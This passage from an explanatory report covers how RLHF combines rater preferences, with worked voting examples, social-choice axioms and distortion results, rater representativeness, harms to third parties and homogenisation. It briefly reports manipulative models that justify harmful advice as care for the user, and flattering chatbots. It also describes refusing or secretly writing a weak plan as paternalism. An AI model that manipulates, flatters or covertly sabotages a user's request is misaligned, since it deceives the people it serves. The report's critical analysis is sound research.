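If approval is such a poor guide, a developer might want to train models to serve people's interests whatever they ask for, but critics could object that this is paternalistic. Adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. The cook knows his savings, his marriage and how much he hates his job, while the chatbot has only four paragraphs to go on. A model's mistaken idea of the good life would also reach hundreds of millions of people, far more than a friend's bad advice. And a company could use "your long-term interest" to justify training that serves its own interests.

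Two of the studies strengthen the objection. When Williams and colleagues had their manipulative models reason before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, which shows that a model can easily express concern for people while being rewarded for exploiting them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, who documented the harms of deference, also reject giving models a fixed set of good values to apply to everyone. In their view, an AI that substitutes its own judgement for the user's risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions.

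One answer is that much of the improvement does not require overriding what users want. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment had asked for an 8K television. The chatbot trained on later ratings served them better by telling them truthfully what was in stock, and they were just as satisfied at the time. Correcting a false belief gives people more control over a decision. Most of the gap between what users approve of and what they would prefer if informed comes from such false beliefs, and a developer can correct them without deciding what a good life is.

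Another answer is that training on approval is not neutral. Developers who record a thumbs-up at the end of a chat instead of a rating a week later favour the user's immediate reaction over their later judgement of the result. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot made participants less willing to apologise, though they hadn't asked for that. Developers influence users whichever measure they choose, so respecting users' autonomy can't simply mean maximising thumbs-ups.

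OpenAI's October 2026 text takes a position between the two. It asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think, but warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, the model can tell a user that they might regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if they had already decided against sending it. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people and then letting them go ahead, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

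This policy works well for the cook up to a point. The chatbot should tell him about the liability in the lease, since he asked for honesty and would obviously want to know. It can ask once how the hours would fit with his children. If he still wants the café, it should help him write the best business plan it can. Refusing, or secretly writing a weak plan so that the bank turns him down, would be paternalism, which the objection rightly condemns. The policy gives less guidance on which facts to raise. Any plan has dozens of risks, and mentioning the six most frightening ones would influence his decision as much as praising the menu would.

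It also assumes that the person can reflect. Someone in the grip of a delusion will fit relevant information into the delusion, and a child may not yet be able to weigh consequences years away. Most people accept some paternalism in such cases from doctors and parents, though perhaps not from software companies. The hard question is therefore how to detect these cases, since a model has to judge from text alone who is in crisis. If it is too cautious, it treats ordinary sadness as an emergency.

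Users can also choose to limit their own later requests. A student might turn on study mode in September, then demand the answer when tired late one night. A user's later instruction ordinarily replaces the earlier one, so the student would get the answer. An operator could instead let students decide, when they turn on study mode, how hard it should be to switch off.

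## Individual ratings and collective interests

When a student makes study mode hard to switch off, the choice mostly affects that student. A developer who trains one model for every student has to combine their preferences, and this can go wrong in three ways. Raters may disagree with one another. They may also have different preferences from the people who use the model. And an answer may affect people who neither rated it nor asked for it, such as the classmates of a student who hands in an AI-written essay. A better voting rule can help with disagreement but can't correct a skewed sample of raters, and even a perfectly representative sample of users leaves out people who don't use the model.

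### Fifty-one raters against forty-nine

Suppose the algebra tutor can respond in three ways. Answer A gives the whole solution, B works the first step and leaves the rest, and C only asks a leading question. Of 100 raters, 51 rank the answers A, B, C. The other 49 want some help but think the full solution is the worst option, so they rank B, C, A.

Suppose raters compare three responses in pairs. They prefer A to B by 51 to 49, A to C by 51 to 49, and B to C by 100 to 0. A wins both of its head-to-head votes, but a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula to equal numbers of each comparison scores B highest. With C's score set to 0, A scores 0.80 and B scores 1.51.

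| Pair | Raters' choices | Choices the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51–49 | 33–67 |
| A against C | 51–49 | 69–31 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 82–18 |

The raters place A almost level with both B and C, but B far above C. No single scale can represent all three comparisons. The fitted scale puts A between B and C, so it predicts the wrong winner between A and B.

At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A won 102 comparisons (51 + 51), B won 149 and C won 49, and the predictions in the table give the same totals. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the scores follow the order of the totals. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, would also give the answers these totals. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved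 that, in general, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count if the comparisons are unlimited and evenly spread and the scores are unrestricted.

This can happen even when the majority isn't narrow, because with these two rankings A comes first only if more than two-thirds of raters favour it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which three of five people like blue best but red wins by seven points to six.

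The result also depends on which answers the developer compares and how often. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would win. A would also catch up with B if raters compared the two about 25 times as often as the other pairs. If the model produces ten rewordings of C, they favor B, which wins 100 comparisons against each one while A wins only 51. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard reward learning is sensitive to such copies, and a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), notes that language models naturally produce many versions of the same answer.

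Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, to remove noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. A then comes first, so the majority vote changes which answer the tutor will learn to give.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities when only one person labels each comparison. But the recorded majority is then just that person's choice, and a rater drawn at random from these 100 would choose B over A 49% of the time. The same paper cites a result that, under general assumptions about raters' preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. In a cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so every ranking contradicts some majority.

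### Whether B is the worse choice

B is probably the better answer, and it is nobody's last choice. If each rater's favourite has a value of 1, their least favourite has a value of 0, and the 51 place a value of *x* on B, then the average value is 0.51 for A and 0.49 + 0.51*x* for B. B therefore does more good as long as the majority consider it even slightly better than C (*x* above about 0.04).

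This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose the 51 have an exam in the morning and the 49 hardly care, so the 49's values count for a tenth as much. If *x* is 0.5, A's total is 51 and B's is about 30. Each person still ranks the answers the same way as when the stakes were equal. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that receives only comparisons can always rank answers by their average value.

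They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to university. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students on low incomes. Suppose mentioning the grant takes 1 point from each of 80 students, who find it distracting, and gives 50 points to each of another 20. The net gain is 920 points, but the students would rate the mention 80 to 20 against. Training at β = 0.5 would then cut the chance of mentioning the grant from 50% to about 6%. A majority vote would also leave out the grant, so replacing the Borda count with majority rule would not solve this problem.

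Giving little weight to strong feelings has some advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the opposite worry, that the Borda count favours bland answers everyone can accept over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Favouring bland answers may be reasonable for an algebra hint, but it probably isn't for a poem.

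Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If 48 of the 51 falsely put B last, B's total drops from 149 to 101, and A wins with 102. Paid raters have little reason to do this, and they rarely know which answers are close to winning. An organised group of users clicking thumbs-down does have a reason, and it knows which answers it wants to mark down.

### Two axioms that reward models can break

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, tests voting rules against axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the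 scores follow that ranking. (The paper requires this only when the reward model is able to express the ranking.)

The tutor example breaks the majority axiom, since the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. It can't break Pareto optimality as long as the scores are unrestricted, because an answer that everyone prefers to another always has a higher Borda count. Real reward models restrict the scores, since they have to generalise to answers that nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues assume that a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that each rater also ranks answers by some weighted sum. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss, like other convex losses, can then break both axioms, even when every rater supplies a complete ranking.

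A model can learn the reverse of what everybody wants. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how with a case like this one. A single rater cares about accuracy twice as much as about the number of worked steps. Compared with a plain answer, a long answer has one more unit of steps, and a careful answer has 0.1 fewer units of steps but 0.1 more units of accuracy. The rater prefers the careful answer to the plain one. But if the total size of the model's weights is limited, the model reduces its loss most by fitting the large difference in steps between the long and plain answers. It therefore puts nearly all its weight on steps and ranks the careful answer below the plain one.

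With many raters, disagreement has the same effect as an imposed limit, because training heavily penalises a large score gap whenever some raters chose the other answer. Hollender and Kraiczy show that somewhat richer reward models, including small neural networks with bounded weights, can fail in the same way. They also show that reward models that are weighted sums regain Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size, although majority consistency can still fail there.

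These proofs show that failures are possible, but not how common they are. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured failure rates on a dataset in which members of five-person groups each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic they were deliberating about. A Bradley-Terry model using weighted sums reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences. Their own method, which directly penalises such reversals, cut these rates to 0.4% and 1.7%. However, they counted reversals on the same rankings they had used for fitting, and the features came from a small, fixed text model. A large reward model that adjusts its own features might do better or worse.

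Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the answer with the most head-to-head victories among those that a weighted sum could put there. It never overrules a unanimous preference. They present their results as a way to compare methods and do not claim that the rule trains better models.

### How much average value comparisons can lose

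*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value users can lose under a training method, which axioms don't show. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the average value of the best achievable policy to the average value of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the value that was possible.

They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and that these values are comparable between people. Each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry formula, choosing *a* over *b* with probability σ(*k*[*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)]). Here *k* describes how reliably people choose the answer they value more. (Their paper calls it β, which in this report is the weight on the KL penalty.) If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

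$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

even with an unlimited number of users. This is 1.08 at *k* = 1 and 2.5 at *k* = 5.

A population resembling the Pell Grant example shows why. Take *k* = 5, and suppose one special answer has a value of 1 for 2.5% of users and 0 for everyone else. Each of the other answers has a value of 0.01 for the remaining 97.5% and 0 for the small group. The small group nearly always chooses the special answer, while everyone else leans slightly against it, and these effects cancel so that every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer's average value is about two and a half times that of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. If each user made several linked comparisons, a more elaborate method might find it.

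Without a limit on KL divergence, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 at *k* = 5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in *k*. The problem arises when raters compare different answers from those the model can give. Suppose raters mostly compare A and B with a popular answer C, which the reference model almost never writes. The scores will then describe how A and B do against C, but the trained policy has to choose between A and B. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

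An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in head-to-head votes. It doesn't give answers scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion equals the lower bound, so no method has a better worst-case guarantee. It can still do worse than other methods in some cases. In the tutor example, unrestricted Nash learning would always give A, because A wins every vote, although B does more good under most assumptions about what the raters value.

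### When raters differ from users

Even a perfect voting rule gives the wrong result if the voters are unrepresentative. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a policy trained on the pooled ratings of unrepresentative contractors does not optimise "society's preferences". InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors were one such group. The effects can be visible in a finished model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to US opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups, and found that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans.

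*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built to study such differences. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. The participants held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, rated the answers, and filled in a survey about themselves, so researchers can link each rating to information about the person who gave it. The ranking of the models depended on who was in the sample. In simulations where a small group's ratings determined which model everybody would use, the makeup of the group affected how satisfied the whole population was with the choice.

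PRISM participants also chose what to talk about, and different groups raised different subjects. A skewed group of raters can therefore distort both the questions in the training data and the ratings of the answers. Some disagreements, however, are about facts rather than values. In a PRISM comparison that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a user asks who the South African president is, and one model names Jacob Zuma while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa. A developer should settle that by checking the date, regardless of the raters' demographics.

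The Community Alignment dataset addresses a different problem, which is that raters can choose only from the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, Brazil, France, Italy and India. People's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If all the candidate answers express roughly the same values, a rater with different values can only pick the least bad one. The reward model then never learns what that rater wanted, even if more raters from the same country are added.

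The researchers therefore prompted a model to write candidates that differed from one another, which made it much easier to learn the preferences of different groups. They collected almost 200,000 comparisons this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that each annotator saw four answers and chose one.

Developers who use a representative sample of raters still have to decide whom it should represent. A sample matched to the US census would be a poor guide for a product whose users mostly live in India, and a sample of current users leaves out people the product has already put off. The sample also has to be large enough. In a random sample of 100 raters, a split of 51 to 49 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so most of the population could easily favour the response that was less popular in the sample.

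### People outside the conversation

Suppose 100 people apply for the same job, and a polished letter from a chatbot adds 1 point to the sender's prospects and takes 0.02 points from each of the other 99. Each applicant who asks for a letter benefits from it and would reasonably give it a thumbs-up. But if all 100 ask for one, each gains 1 point from their own letter and loses 1.98 from the others, a net loss of 0.98. Ratings of individual letters could not reveal this loss, because each letter helped the person rating it.

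Something like this may be happening to written applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied application letters on a freelancing site, where a carefully tailored letter used to be a sign of a good worker. They estimate that if letters no longer carried this information, employers would hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Some applicants would gain, but employers would choose less well. These estimates depend on the assumptions of an economic model of the market.

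Other harms fall on one identifiable person. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a flattering chatbot made users less willing to apologise after a quarrel, but the other party to the quarrel can't rate the chatbot's answers. A landlord who asks for a frightening letter to a tenant, or a shop owner who asks for twenty convincing fake reviews, would also rate the answer highly if it met the request. Paid raters could mark such answers down, but only if their guidelines tell them to consider people who aren't in the conversation.

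Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how a developer could count these effects. They assume that each person's gain from a model's decisions is a weighted sum of the outcomes of those decisions. The developer can then maximise the total gain while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Suppose one policy gives two groups +5 and −2, and another gives them +2 and 0. The first has the higher total, 3 against 2. If no group may lose more than 1, the best choice is to use each policy half the time, which gives the groups +3.5 and −1. The total is then 2.5, half a point lower than without the limit.

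The researchers applied their method to real preferences about allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, where one decision clearly affects many people. The method would be harder to apply to a general chatbot because the developer would first have to know who is affected by millions of different answers, and how much each of those people gains or loses.

### More uniform writing and ideas

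A model that gives everyone the most popular answer can make people's work more alike, even if each answer is good. As with sycophancy, strong training turns a small majority among raters into a large majority of outputs. If 55% of raters prefer one opening for an essay to another, the reward gap is about 0.2. Training at β = 0.1 then raises the favoured opening's share of essays from 50% to 88%.

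Experiments support this. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF substantially reduced the variety of a model's outputs compared with supervised fine-tuning, although it also helped the model cope with unfamiliar inputs. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with plain GPT-3, or with InstructGPT. Essays by different people became more similar with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The text that people wrote themselves was no less varied, so the extra similarity came from the model's text. InstructGPT had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

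In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with access to ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by people who could request up to five ideas as about 8% more novel than those written without help, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another, so although each writer had a reason to use the tool, its use made the collection as a whole less varied.

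The pressure affects some people more than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave AI writing suggestions to people in India and the United States. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles.

How much this matters depends on the task. Nobody is worse off if every student solves two equations by the same method, but a research field loses something if everyone asks the same model which question to study next. The experiments involved short texts and usually one model, and they didn't run long enough to show whether people's own ideas narrowed. Using several competing models might not restore the variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that models from different developers gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

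### Asking the public

Developers can ask the public what principles a model should follow, which at least lets people speak as citizens instead of as customers judging one answer. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

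The public's constitution overlapped by about half with Anthropic's and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it was about as capable and helpful as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and it showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. These results are encouraging for one experiment, but the method kept only statements that were popular across different groups of participants. Participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good above individual liberty or the reverse, so neither principle was included. Keeping only points of consensus leaves the most contested questions to the company.

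OpenAI took a different approach in its collective alignment work, published in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their rankings with what its Model Spec recommended. The rankings and the spec mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted changes to the spec, adopted some, and held back others. Rankings of concrete answers are harder to misread than slogans about fairness. But OpenAI chose the questions, used its models to write the answers, and decided which objections to accept.

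Both exercises were cheap compared with training a frontier model. Time and authority are bigger obstacles than money. A thousand people can't rule on every new situation, public opinion changes, and a company that promised to obey the result would give up control over its product. Neither company made that promise. The public can also approve of harm to a minority, unless a limit like the one Wojtowicz and colleagues proposed prevents it.

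### More than one reward

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group of raters, rather than one for everyone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) do this in *MaxMin-RLHF*, then train the policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. In their experiments, this raised win rates for minority groups by more than 33% without worsening the majority's results.

However, it can reduce the average. In the tutor example, suppose the 51 value B at 0.5. Always giving B produces an average value of 0.745, with 0.5 for the larger group and 1 for the smaller. The policy that is best for the worst-off group gives B two-thirds of the time and A one-third, and both groups then get 0.667. This calculation doesn't depend on group size, so the result would be the same if the smaller group had one member.

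Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid defining groups. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's input. They tested it on Anthropic's public ratings, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of jailbreak attempts. Judging answers by the low end of the predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Using the low end suits answers that some people consider dangerous, but if applied to every answer, it would favour bland ones even more than the Borda count does.

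A product with information about its users can give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a version of Nash learning that does this for overlapping groups. Handling every combination of ten groups separately could require 1,024 training problems, but this method learns a single policy, and the data it needs grow only slowly with the number of groups. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group got about 93% of the value of its best fixed choice, compared with 78% under ordinary Nash learning.

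Collecting enough data from small groups is still expensive, because a group that makes up 1% of users contributes only about 100 of every 10,000 comparisons. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance and identify who belongs to each one, both in training and in use. Identifying people who like dark roast is easy, but identifying people by religion or income is much more sensitive. Coffee is also an unusually simple case, because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else.

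### A different answer for each user

Personalisation by prompt takes this furthest. The product puts a description of the user in the context window, which requires no further training. In the tutor example, the 51 would get A and the 49 would get B, so everyone would receive their favourite and the average value would be 1, which no single answer can achieve.

The product can only do this if the description is accurate, which requires collecting and storing personal information. This information also raises the risk of sycophancy, whether it comes from a profile or from earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that earlier conversations revealing someone's personality increased inappropriate agreement, even when they came from a different person. A profile can also record that a student likes full solutions without showing whether they are good for that student.

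Personalisation is easiest to justify for differences in taste. It is riskier when people disagree about facts or politics, because two people who ask about the same election could each receive the account they already believe. An operator can limit this risk by letting a user's profile change the tone, language and level of detail but not the factual claims. However, models may not keep style and facts separate, since even training on warmer wording made them less accurate.

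Personalisation doesn't help people outside the conversation and can make their position worse. The landlord gets an even more effective letter, while the profile still leaves out the tenant's interests. The same chatbot will write an equally good reply for the tenant, but this protects only tenants who know to ask for one.
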